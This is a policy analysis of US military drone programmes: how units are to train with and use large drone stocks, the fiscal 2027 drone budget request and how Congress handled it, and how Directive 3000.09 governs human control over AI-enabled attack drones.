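Wherever the drones end up, units have to learn to use them in large numbers. Hegseth's July 2025 memo ordered the services to classify Group 1 and 2 drones as consumables instead of durable property. A unit normally has to track each piece of durable property and explain its loss, which gives a commander a good reason to avoid flying an expensive drone. The military expects units to use up consumables such as ammunition.

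The memo also let colonels and Navy captains buy small drones, test them and approve them for use, powers that higher offices had mostly kept. Several of its other orders came with deadlines:

- Every squad would have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026.
- The boards that approve armed drones would answer requests within 30 days, and officials would certify batteries within a week.
- Within 90 days, the services would choose at least three national ranges for drone training, including one with areas over water.
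- Major training events across the military would include drones by 2027.

The squad target is nominally easy to meet. An Army infantry brigade with three battalions has about 81 rifle squads. Companies had delivered 13,440 drones by late August, enough to give each squad in 30 such brigades about five. A squad that used one a day would run out within a week.

Arranging training takes longer than delivering the drones. In March 2026, eight months after the memo, Owen West told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the services would have to establish training hubs and schools because of the coming deliveries. Project Agincourt's guidance on creating career fields for robotics was not due until December.

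The services have to decide whether flying attack drones should be a full-time job or a skill that many soldiers learn. Specialists get more practice, and a drone company can concentrate its pilots where they are most needed. A pilot in every squad can respond faster to what the squad sees, but has to keep up every other infantry skill too. Hegseth seems to want both, since he ordered the services to set up experimental drone units and to equip every squad. He also exempted small drones from the joint minimum training standards and let each service set its own. This should speed up training, though pilots from different services may have quite different skills.

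Radio spectrum limits how many drone pilots can train or fight in the same place. On the frequencies that many cheap FPV drones use for video, about eight pilots can usually fly at once before their signals interfere. An infantry company with nine rifle squads could exceed that if each squad flew one drone, even without enemy jamming. Fibre-optic drones avoid the problem, and digital radios reduce it. In the United States, units also need permission to use many frequencies, and practising with jammers can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones. Hegseth ordered faster spectrum approvals and told base commanders to work with the civilian aviation regulator to open more airspace.

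He gave no instructions on where to store armed drones. If 100,000 drones each carry a 2-kilogram warhead, the warheads weigh 200 tonnes. Units have to keep explosives well away from barracks and roads, and should not store lithium batteries, which can catch fire, next to the explosives. Storing the warheads separately makes the drones much easier to house. But a unit then has to bring drones, batteries and warheads together before it can attack, and on Taiwan it might have to do this under bombardment.

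### How many people it takes to use 100,000 drones in a month

A pilot who flies five one-way sorties a day for 20 days a month, losing the other days to rest, moves and bad weather, would use 100 drones a month. At that rate, using 100,000 drones in a month would take 1,000 pilots. If pilots average only two sorties a day, because targets are scarce or crews have to keep hiding, it would take 2,500.

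Pilots also need support staff. If a technician spends an hour checking each drone, charging its battery and fitting its warhead, and works 200 hours a month, the 100,000 drones would need 500 technicians. Adding one reconnaissance operator for every two pilots would bring the total, including pilots, to 2,000 people, not counting drivers, guards, repairers or replacements for casualties.

Autonomy could reduce this number in two ways. One pilot might supervise five drones at a time, or guidance software might make each drone more likely to hit. The table uses assumed hit rates of 20% without the software and 60% with it. In every case, the force aims for 20,000 hits and needs the same number of reconnaissance operators to find the targets.

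| Arrangement | Drones used | Pilots | Technicians | Reconnaissance operators | Total people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone, 20% hit | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| One pilot for five drones, 20% hit | 100,000 | 200 | 500 | 500 | 1,200 |
| One pilot per drone, 60% hit | 33,300 | 333 | 167 | 500 | 1,000 |
| One pilot for five drones, 60% hit | 33,300 | 67 | 167 | 500 | About 730 |

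Letting one pilot supervise five drones cuts the number of pilots by 80% but the total number of people needed by only 40%, because somebody still has to prepare every drone and find every target. Better guidance reduces that total slightly more and also saves 66,700 drones, worth about $330 million at $5,000 each. On these assumptions, software that makes each drone more accurate is a better first purchase than software that lets one person control many drones. Supervising five drones also leaves a pilot less time to check each target.

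A thousand pilots is not many for the US military, since one pilot in every rifle squad of 12 infantry brigades would nearly supply them. But keeping them in practice would be expensive. If each pilot used up 20 drones a month in training, the group would need 240,000 a year, which would cost $1.2 billion at $5,000 each, more than the Drone Dominance Program's whole budget. Simulators can replace many of these flights, and in his memo, Hegseth encourages commanders to prefer drones that come with simulators.

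### Drones that go out of date

Hirono asked Metz where the military would store 300,000 drones and whether they would become obsolete. Metz replied that troops would use most of them in training within months. That is a good answer for small drones if training uses them that fast.

A stock of 100,000 drones with 240,000 passing through it each year would turn over every five months, so it would stay fairly new as long as units used the oldest drones first. But if Congress cut the training budget, the drones in reserve would start to age, even though their total number would stay the same.

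Others argue that the military should pay for the capacity to make drones instead of storing them. At a June 2026 Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, *To Receive Testimony on Army Force Modernization* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly described Ukrainian drones that fly more than 800 kilometres. He said the United States should learn from them and build the capacity to make such weapons, though perhaps not keep them "on the shelf right now". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that he wanted both. Senator Kevin Cramer then asked how the Army could sign long contracts, which attract investment, and still buy up-to-date equipment. Lieutenant General Miles Brown said the Army must be able to hold a new competition whenever better technology matures.

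The United States could not easily rely on production capacity in a war over Taiwan. Paparo wants a month of heavy attacks at the start of the war. If American factories made 12,000 small drones a month, the rate needed to deliver the programme's second phase on time, they would supply only 12% of the 100,000 in the example. Those drones would also have to cross the Pacific and get past the Chinese fleet. Almost everything used in the first month would therefore have to be in the region already, and new production would matter only if the war lasted longer.

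The long-range drones that American forces would need most are also the most likely to sit in storage for years. FPV pilots have to practise constantly, but LUCAS crews can rehearse most of a launch without firing anything, so training would use up few LUCAS drones. Replaceable electronics would be especially useful for drones stored this long. If the parts that age make up $10,000 of a $35,000 drone, updating 10,000 drones would cost $100 million, compared with $350 million for new ones.

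## The budget requests and the weapons the drones might replace

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for drones, defences against them and related work in fiscal 2027. It wanted most of the money for its drone plan at once, even though drones need funding every year, because troops use them up in training and the electronics in stored drones go out of date. By early December Congress had approved none of the money, and the Republicans, who planned to pass it without Democratic votes, had lost the House.

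### Where the $53.6 billion would go

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the request into five parts:

| Part | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases and "industrial demand signal" | $16.9 billion | Uncrewed aircraft, boats, underwater vehicles and ground vehicles |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion | Fixed and mobile defences and interceptors, with protection for more than 250 sites |
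| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, thousands of containers and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software that lets different drones work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Personnel, exercises and the training of operators and planners |

Less than a third of the money would buy uncrewed vehicles. The department keeps further details classified, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that share would go to one-way attack drones.

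The logistics share is surprisingly large, at 80 cents for every dollar spent on the vehicles, but it makes sense given the distances in the Pacific. Commercial ships could move containers of drones between leased sites without tying up military transport. The software share is more than four times Replicator's whole budget and addresses the problem Aditi Kumar thought hardest.

News reports often give a larger total of about $74 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) adds $20.6 billion to the Drone Dominance request for other programmes, including the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the MQ-25 refuelling drone, some one-way attack drones and more defences against small drones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig counts $54.0 billion for autonomous systems, which is close to the Drone Dominance request, but it leaves out that request's $14.4 billion for defences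 against drones and includes about $14.8 billion from other programmes. If both sources draw on the same set of programmes, about $20 billion of the $74 billion would pay for defences against drones.

A year earlier the Pentagon had asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The new request is about 4.5 times that total. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that spending would triple, so the newspaper may have used a different baseline. Both comparisons probably exaggerate the yearly increase, because the department calls the $53.6 billion a "multi-year investment" without saying how many years it covers. If it covers three years, it comes to about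 $18 billion a year, and the fiscal 2027 total would be about 2.3 times the previous request.

Nearly all the growth would go through the DAWG, whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. That appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). An office that size would struggle to spend 240 times as much by itself, and Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that the services would carry out many of the programmes.

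The Pentagon wants to give the DAWG research money, which is more flexible than procurement money. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with Hurst, said this suits equipment that changes within weeks. He added that with research funds "you just typically don't buy a large lot of one particular thing". Research money is therefore better suited to testing ten designs than to buying 100,000 copies of the best one.

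### A one-time payment for a lasting force

On the October 14 panel, Hegseth said the Pentagon was requesting roughly $50 billion through reconciliation. Oliverio calls this separate from the $53.6 billion, but also writes that the budget request does not make clear whether it is the same money. It very probably is, because the department's overview places the entire $53.6 billion inside a $350 billion package for Congress to pass through reconciliation. In November Hegseth was still asking for $350 billion "at a minimum", with no sign of another $50 billion.

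Hegseth described the money as a one-time investment to speed up development and production. In April, Hurst had similarly called the whole $350 billion "kind of a one-time plus up" and said it would give the Pentagon more flexibility over when to commit the funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

Some of the request is for one-time purchases, including most of the containers and the first stock of drones. But pilots need pay and practice every year, and the defences at 250 sites need crews and spare parts. If the money runs out in fiscal 2029, for example, the services will have to cover these costs from their regular budgets or shrink the new units.

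Reconciliation has worked as a way to fund drones before. The law that funds the Drone Dominance Program passed in July 2025, and the Pentagon was ready to order 30,000 drones the following March. But it is already unclear who will keep buying drones after that program's last competition, and the same uncertainty would apply to the new request, which is almost fifty times as large.

The Senate Appropriations Committee, which has a Republican majority, objects to funding programmes through reconciliation. It argues that one-time money discourages companies from investing. It also notes that when Congress hasn't passed regular spending bills by the start of the fiscal year, a stopgap bill usually continues the previous year's regular funding but does not extend programmes paid for by a reconciliation law.

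The committee also objects that the Pentagon is slow to commit the money. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, only half of the funds had been committed. This weakens Hegseth's claim that a one-time payment would speed things up, although Hurst's flexibility partly allows for a slow pace. Large projects also take time to put under contract however Congress funds them.

The committee also has an institutional interest, because reconciliation lets the armed services committees, instead of the appropriators, write the spending provisions. Still, its concern about control is reasonable. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 law came without the usual statement linking each sum to a budget line. Members would find it hard to check what the money had bought, with $53.6 billion going to one office and many of the details classified.

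### What Congress had done by December 2026

The annual defence bills contain only a small part of the drone money, because the Pentagon asked for $1 billion for the DAWG outside reconciliation. The House approved that sum in the defence policy bill it passed on July 22, and the Senate Armed Services Committee included it in its version. The House Appropriations Committee also provided $1 billion, along with $1.4 billion for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

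The other $53.6 billion would need a separate bill, so these votes don't reject it. But the Senate Armed Services Committee seems to want more information. Its bill would restrict the DAWG's funds and Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon delivers reports that earlier laws require.

Senate appropriators went further in November, putting into the regular budget nearly $69 billion that the administration wanted through reconciliation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* shows that they funded far more of the munitions request than of the drone request. The administration had asked for $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multiyear contracts for critical munitions, and the committee provided $40.6 billion for such contracts. It provided $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG and $2 billion for the counter-drone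 task force. Those two additions equal about 9% of the $53.6 billion request.

The reconciliation bill was in trouble well before the elections. In June two senior Republican appropriators, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, doubted that it could pass the Senate. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Trump's plans for ships, munitions and missile defence also depended on the bill. Ken Calvert, who chairs the House's defence appropriations subcommittee, had told Air Force officials that priority needs belong in the base budget or in a supplemental bill for the war.

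Democrats won the House in November and take control on January 3, 2027, so Republicans have until then to pass a bill on party lines. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that reconciliation was probably no longer an option. The expected new chairman of the House Armed Services Committee was discussing a $1 trillion cap on defence spending, about $150 billion less than the administration's base request, which excludes the extra package.

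Trump and Hegseth pressed Republicans to pass the $350 billion before then. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reports that Senator Tom Cotton said the party had committed to doing "everything humanly possible", and that Senator John Kennedy wanted to start with money for the military and at least try. A week later, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said it was an "open question" whether the package had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a bill of that size was "not going to happen", and that a smaller one would have to cover the shortfall left by operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

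Budget analysts were also planning for less than the administration's $1.5 trillion. Rainey describes four options from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank, that range from $1.05 trillion to $1.15 trillion. Options from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, range from $1 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The largest of these is about $250 billion below the administration's figure.

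On December 3, eight days before government funding was due to expire, Thune took a first step towards a bill combining stopgap funding with the defence policy act and other measures. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could replenish munitions while blocking money for offensive operations against Iran. The two parties had not agreed on a full-year defence budget.

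The $53.6 billion is therefore very unlikely to pass in anything like its original form. If the Senate's additional $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion the Pentagon requested, the DAWG will probably receive between $1 billion and $4 billion for fiscal 2027. That would be 2% to 7% of what the Pentagon wanted for it, but still 4 to 18 times its fiscal 2026 budget.

### What "millions" would cost

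Whether the Pentagon can afford millions of drones depends mainly on how many of them are long-range. The table gives the price of one million drones for different mixes of long-range and small drones. It uses $35,000 for a long-range drone and two prices for a small one, the $2,300 the Pentagon originally hoped to pay and the $5,000 it paid in the first phase of the Drone Dominance Program.

| Mix in one million drones | Small drones at $2,300 | Small drones at $5,000 |
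|---|---|---|
| All small | $2.3 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 90% small, 10% long-range | $5.6 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 75% small, 25% long-range | $10.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Half and half | $18.7 billion | $20.0 billion |
| All long-range | $35.0 billion | $35.0 billion |

If small drones cost $5,000 each, the long-range drones in the 90–10 mix are a tenth of the total but account for 44% of the cost. The $16.9 billion for uncrewed vehicles could buy about 3.4 million small drones at that price, or about 480,000 long-range ones, if the Pentagon spent none of it on boats or ground vehicles.

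The much smaller sums in the Senate bill could also buy many drones. An extra $3 billion would buy 600,000 small drones at $5,000 each, so the Pentagon could in principle reach millions within a few years without the $53.6 billion. But the DAWG is responsible for larger drones, and the same money would buy only about 86,000 of those. Congress could therefore fund Hegseth's total fairly cheaply and still leave forces in the Pacific short of drones with enough range.

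The purchase price is only part of the cost. Take the 90–10 mix at $5,000, which costs $8 billion, and suppose the Pentagon wants to be able to use all 900,000 small drones within three months of a war. If each pilot uses 100 drones a month, that takes 3,000 pilots. Other costs follow:

- **Warheads:** If a warhead and its safety device cost $1,000, which is an assumption, the small drones need another $900 million.
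- **Training:** If each pilot uses up 20 drones a month in practice, the pilots need 720,000 a year, at a cost of $3.6 billion.
- **Replacement:** Practice would keep the stock of small drones fairly new. For the 100,000 long-range drones, updating $10,000 of electronics in each one every five years costs $200 million a year.

The force would cost $8.9 billion to set up and $3.8 billion a year to maintain, excluding pay, transport and storage. The five-year total would be about $28 billion, more than two-thirds of it yearly spending. If simulators replaced half of the practice flights, the yearly cost would fall to $2 billion and the five-year total to about $19 billion.

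The force would cost $2 billion to $4 billion a year, well under 1% of the defence budget, so the United States could afford it. But it would have to be a regular part of the budget, and a one-time payment would cover less than half of its five-year cost.

### Fighters, ships and missiles in the same budget

Hegseth presents cheap drones as a correction to decades of buying costly weapons, but his budget would also buy more of those weapons. It would raise spending on air power by 26%, to $102 billion, and on new ships by 46%. The figures below come from the Department of War, the Congressional Research Service and the Senate Appropriations Committee.

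| Programme | Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027 | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | 85, up from 47 | Senate appropriators would fund about 57 |
| F-15EX fighter | 24, up from 22 | House and Senate policy bills keep 24 |
| Arleigh Burke destroyer | 1 | House and Senate policy bills authorise 2 |
| E-7A airborne radar aircraft | None | House appropriators add $1.55 billion |
| Black Hawk helicopter | 1 | House policy bill authorises 7 |
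| Chinook helicopter | 5 | House policy bill authorises 12 |

The clearest cuts are to the E-7A and the two helicopters, and small attack drones could not replace any of them. The E-7A monitors hundreds of kilometres of airspace, and the helicopters carry troops and cargo. The Army also wants $2.3 billion for a new assault aircraft, which is a more obvious successor to the Black Hawk than a small drone.

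The cuts would have saved little. House appropriators restored the E-7A and put more money into both helicopters, at a total cost of about $2.6 billion, or 5% of the drone request. The Pentagon had already changed its mind about the E-7A, according to *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (Insinna, 2026).

The Pentagon planned to buy the drones in addition to its other weapons, assuming that Congress would provide the extra $350 billion. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that without the money, the Pentagon might have to weigh "exquisite weapons and systems" against cheap drones and ask how many of the former it was willing to "sacrifice" (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The drones would then replace some of those weapons, at least in the budget.

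Giving up F-35s to buy drones would be painful. The reconciliation package would fund 53 of the 85 planned F-35s, at about $127 million each. Without it, the Pentagon would buy only 32, fewer than the year before. One million small drones at $5,000 each would cost about as much as 39 F-35s, more than the 32 in the base request.

Congress seems to be moving in the opposite direction from Michael's proposal. When Senate appropriators had to choose what to save from the package, they added 25 F-35s and many missiles, but only a small part of the drone money. The committee had good reason to put missiles first, because the war with Iran had used up stocks that take years to rebuild. The Pentagon could still ask Congress to move money from conventional weapons to drones later.

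Drones threaten established contractors less than Hegseth's speeches suggest. Lockheed Martin and RTX are the main contractors for all nine missiles in the Senate bill's $40.6 billion of new multiyear contracts. The bill also provides $1.9 billion for new types of munitions, where young companies have a better chance of winning work. The large firms may worry more about a separate policy bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which would stop defence contractors from buying back shares or paying dividends, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. Start-ups rarely do either, so they would lose much less.

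For new drone companies, the gap between the request and the bills matters more than Hegseth's promise to open the market. A company that built a factory expecting a share of $16.9 billion could be competing for a share of much less. The Senate's approach would give these companies a smaller market but a better chance of repeat orders, because the committee wants to pay for drones through the yearly budget.

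Cheap cruise missiles may come closer than drones to replacing expensive weapons. The Pentagon wants $300 million to expand production of the Air Force's Family of Affordable Mass Missiles and buy up to 1,000 of them, which works out to about $300,000 per missile. The JASSM-ER, an existing long-range air-launched cruise missile, costs about $3.1 million in the same request. The Senate Armed Services Committee would authorise 3,000 of the cheaper missiles. But the Pentagon also asked for 821 missiles from the JASSM family, so here too it plans to buy the cheap missiles alongside the expensive ones.

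Hegseth may still intend deeper changes. Cancian lists buying "legacy" systems, meaning older types of weapon, as a separate initiative from buying drones. The Pentagon wrote its fiscal 2027 request months before Hegseth announced the drone command, so any large shift away from those older weapons would probably appear first in the fiscal 2028 request.

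## Human control over AI-enabled attack drones

Software that steers a drone after jamming has cut its link, or lets one pilot supervise five drones, could save both people and drones. It also moves some attack decisions from the pilot to the machine. The Pentagon's main rule on how much may be delegated is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is internal policy, so a defense secretary can change it without Congress.

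### What the directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon counts as autonomous even if somebody is watching it and could stop it.

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon has to choose the target or a specific group of targets. Software may find and rank candidates, then steer the weapon to the chosen one. The group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank, so a drone sent to attack any T-72 it finds in a valley is autonomous.

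Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Its other requirements are more concrete:

- A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions.
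- Operators need a display they can understand and a clear way to switch functions on and off.
- The services must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. They must test later changes too, to make sure that safety features still work.

The tests should show that the risk of unintended attacks is "acceptable". The directive distinguishes this from the lowest possible risk, which a weapon that never attacked would have.

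Autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding. These officials check the test plans or results, the legal review and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

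Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming attacks, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. An interceptor drone that protects a base from Shaheds could thus skip the review even if it picked its own targets. An attack drone sent out to hunt for vehicles would need the review even if a person supervised it. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

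### One attack at three levels of control

Suppose a crew has to stop enemy vehicles on a road 10 kilometres away. Who makes each decision depends on the drone:

| Stage | Hand-flown drone | Software guides the last seconds | Drone selects the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | The pilot watches the video | The pilot watches the video | Software searches an area that a person has set |
| Recognition | The pilot | The pilot, perhaps with software marking likely vehicles | Software compares the picture with the types of target a person has loaded |
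| Choice of target | The pilot | The pilot | Software |
| Strike | The pilot steers and can turn away | Software steers, and the pilot can stop it while the link works | Software steers, and a supervisor can stop it while the link works |
| Senior review | No | No, if the drone has no autonomous mode | Yes, for an attack mission, unless an earlier approval covers it |

The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides by hand, although the law of war does. When software guides the drone for the last seconds, the pilot makes the final decision a little earlier. If a school bus pulls up beside the target after the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack. "Fire and forget" missiles have the same limitation, and the directive classes them as semi-autonomous too.

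When a drone selects its own targets, people still decide whether to launch it, where and how long it searches, and what types of target it can attack. But nobody looks at the specific target before the drone hits it.

The same drone may be able to operate under more than one of these arrangements. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. The exemption from senior review depends on whether a weapon has a mode in which it is "intended" to function autonomously, and people can disagree about what was intended. Commanders need permission to use a weapon in ways its approval doesn't cover. But a crew that kept losing drones to jamming would be tempted to switch on the autonomous mode, so a software lock would be a better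 safeguard than an order.

### What officials have said about the drones

Even the more automated drones in the Drone Dominance Program, such as Neros's Archer AI, appear to be semi-autonomous, because their makers describe the operator as still selecting the target.

The Senate Armed Services Committee heard testimony on March 5 that operators are "on the loop" all the time. That phrase usually means that a weapon can act by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Taken literally, the testimony describes autonomous weapons, which would need senior review before troops could use them to attack. It seems more likely that the witness was speaking loosely and meant that a pilot stays involved. "All the time" can't be quite right either, if the software is there to finish attacks after jamming has cut the link. A senator could clear this up by asking whether any drone in the programme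 can choose its own target.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy points towards more autonomy. The first priority project it lists is Swarm Forge, a competition to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI (Department of War, 2026). The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI unless it is set by law, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Directive 3000.09 is not a law, so the board could apparently waive parts of it, though there is no public sign that it has.

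Hegseth said in a January speech at SpaceX that the dangers of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

NPR's report covers an October study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six had found risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are among drones, and some were at an early stage. As of February, the office that helps teach these principles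 had filled three of its 10 authorised positions, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. This shortage is more worrying than the survey results because it concerns the whole department.

Nobody outside the government can tell how often weapons go through the senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop could not get the Pentagon to say whether that had changed (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). A low number of reviews could mean that the military was not building weapons that required one, or that it was categorizing them in ways that avoided the review.

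### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive on June 5 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, and told him to review the policy every year after that. There was no public sign of a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text appears to still be in force.

Trump's memo gives Hegseth a lot of freedom. It requires AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and correct them when necessary. It does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so Hegseth could keep that standard, tighten it or drop it.

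Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought the timetable was too short to revise the policy safely, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would stop an enemy from manipulating autonomous weapons into attacking friendly troops or civilians. He also asked whether enemies might use such incidents to turn allies against hosting American forces. The worry is realistic, because an enemy who learned what the software looks for could park a decoy missile launcher beside a clinic.

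Congress may add its own rules. A provision in the House defence bill would require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The provision would cover software that the directive treats as semi-autonomous. That seems sensible, because a person who approves a computer's suggestions under pressure may be exercising less judgment than the term "semi-autonomous" implies.

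The hardest practical problem for the rewrite is probably that software updates can come weekly or even nightly. For a drone that selects its own targets, teaching the software to recognise a new type of vehicle could be a substantial change that requires another senior review. The three officials responsible for these reviews are too busy to review every drone every week. They could instead approve limits in advance, such as the permitted targets and a maximum error rate in tests, and review only updates that exceed them. The current text already allows changes within the scope of an earlier approval, but it sets no numerical limits.

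### Supervising many drones when the link fails

A supervisor can stop a mistaken attack only if the video arrives, there is time to look at it and the order to stop reaches the drone.

Even with a perfect link, a human supervisor has little time to check targets. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and recognises a vehicle from 300 metres away will hit it in about 11 seconds. If each picture takes five seconds to check, one supervisor can check the targets of two drones in that time. When five drones attack at once, three targets go unchecked. The drones could circle until the supervisor approves, but this drains their batteries and makes them easier to shoot down.

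Experiments suggest something similar. In a 2007 study, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. Each person handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and performance dropped significantly at 16. In 2023, Julie Adams and colleagues reported a more encouraging result from a military field exercise in which one commander directed a swarm of about 100 ground and air robots. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the missions succeeded.

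Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Adams's commander gave orders to groups of robots and left the details to software, while the Navy personnel had to make decisions about individual missiles. One person can probably direct a hundred drones, but can check the targets of far fewer.

Operators who have time to check a computer's target identification may still not check it well. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen, after their computers misidentified the aircraft as missiles. The crews could have intervened but relied on the computers.

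Neither experiment measured what happens when a supervisor loses contact with the drones. Jamming tends to be worst near the target, so the supervisor may first lose contact with the drones that are about to strike. Those drones then have to rely on the instructions they already have. A drone can carry on if a person has approved its target, but one that is still searching can either give up or keep hunting with no human on the loop. If searching drones give up, the enemy can defeat a whole swarm with jammers, which is the problem that autonomy was supposed to solve.

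An unsupervised drone relies on software to recognize its targets, and the published accuracy of such software varies widely with conditions. Major General Daniel Simpson of the Air Force said in 2021 that an experimental program that seemed to be about 90% accurate was only about 25% accurate on pictures taken from a different angle. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in one Army corps could identify a tank correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Pentagon's Maven software and less than 30% for Maven in snow. AI has improved a great deal since then, though a small drone has to run its software on a cheap onboard chip. Enemies would still try to fool better software. The writer Paul Scharre describes an American test in which Marines got past a detection system by doing somersaults or hiding under a cardboard box.

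An example shows how these errors interact with supervision. Suppose drones searching a road find 100 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. The software recognises 90% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for targets, so it selects 90 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones.

- With no supervisor, 18% of the attacks are mistakes.
- With a supervisor who catches four out of five errors, about 4% are.
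- If jamming cuts off that supervisor in half of the attacks, the share rises to about 12%.

On a road with only 100 civilian vehicles, about 2% of the attacks would be mistakes even with no human supervising. Choosing where and when a drone may search can therefore protect civilians as much as a supervisor does, and it still works if the drone is jammed. This works much less well in a town, or if refugees start using a road that was empty when the drone took off.

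Recognising people is harder than recognising vehicles. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A pilot with a clear picture can sometimes recognise such soldiers, but there is little public evidence that drone software can. Small drones are used heavily against infantry, and the case for letting them select targets by themselves is much weaker for people than for tanks or radars.

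### Objections to the directive, and the replies

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the current version left the 2012 directive's ambiguities in place, including the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It argued that the policy helps the United States keep developing autonomous weapons, and that the country would lose exclusive control over any it exported. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic adds in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive covers only the Defense Department, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has carried out many drone strikes, or to police and border forces.

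Pentagon officials thought the original policy was fundamentally sound. One called the 2023 update "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a department website. Supporters told Breaking Defense that the new flow chart and working group would help programmes through the process without major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch would presumably agree that the update added no major new limits, and object to it for that reason.

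The US government has defended the vague wording as deliberate. It argued at the United Nations that the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise that judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. CNAS (2023) notes that the wording has been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant.

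Some flexibility is reasonable, because a base under attack from 50 drones at once might not survive if a person had to approve every shot. But outsiders can't tell from the word "appropriate" whether a particular drone passes, and the Pentagon does not publish the results of its reviews. It could answer much of the criticism without accepting a ban by publishing how many weapons it has reviewed, how many it has rejected and what error rates it allows.

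Supporters of autonomy also point out that people make terrible mistakes. In August 2021 an American crew with full control of a Reaper drone killed 10 civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, because analysts had mistaken an aid worker for a terrorist. Software that made fewer mistakes than people would save lives. But showing that it does would require comparing the two on the same targets in the same conditions, and nobody has published such a comparison for the drones the Pentagon is buying. Software errors can also spread further, because 10,000 drones with the same software may all make the same mistake until somebody notices, whereas two pilots will usually make different ones.

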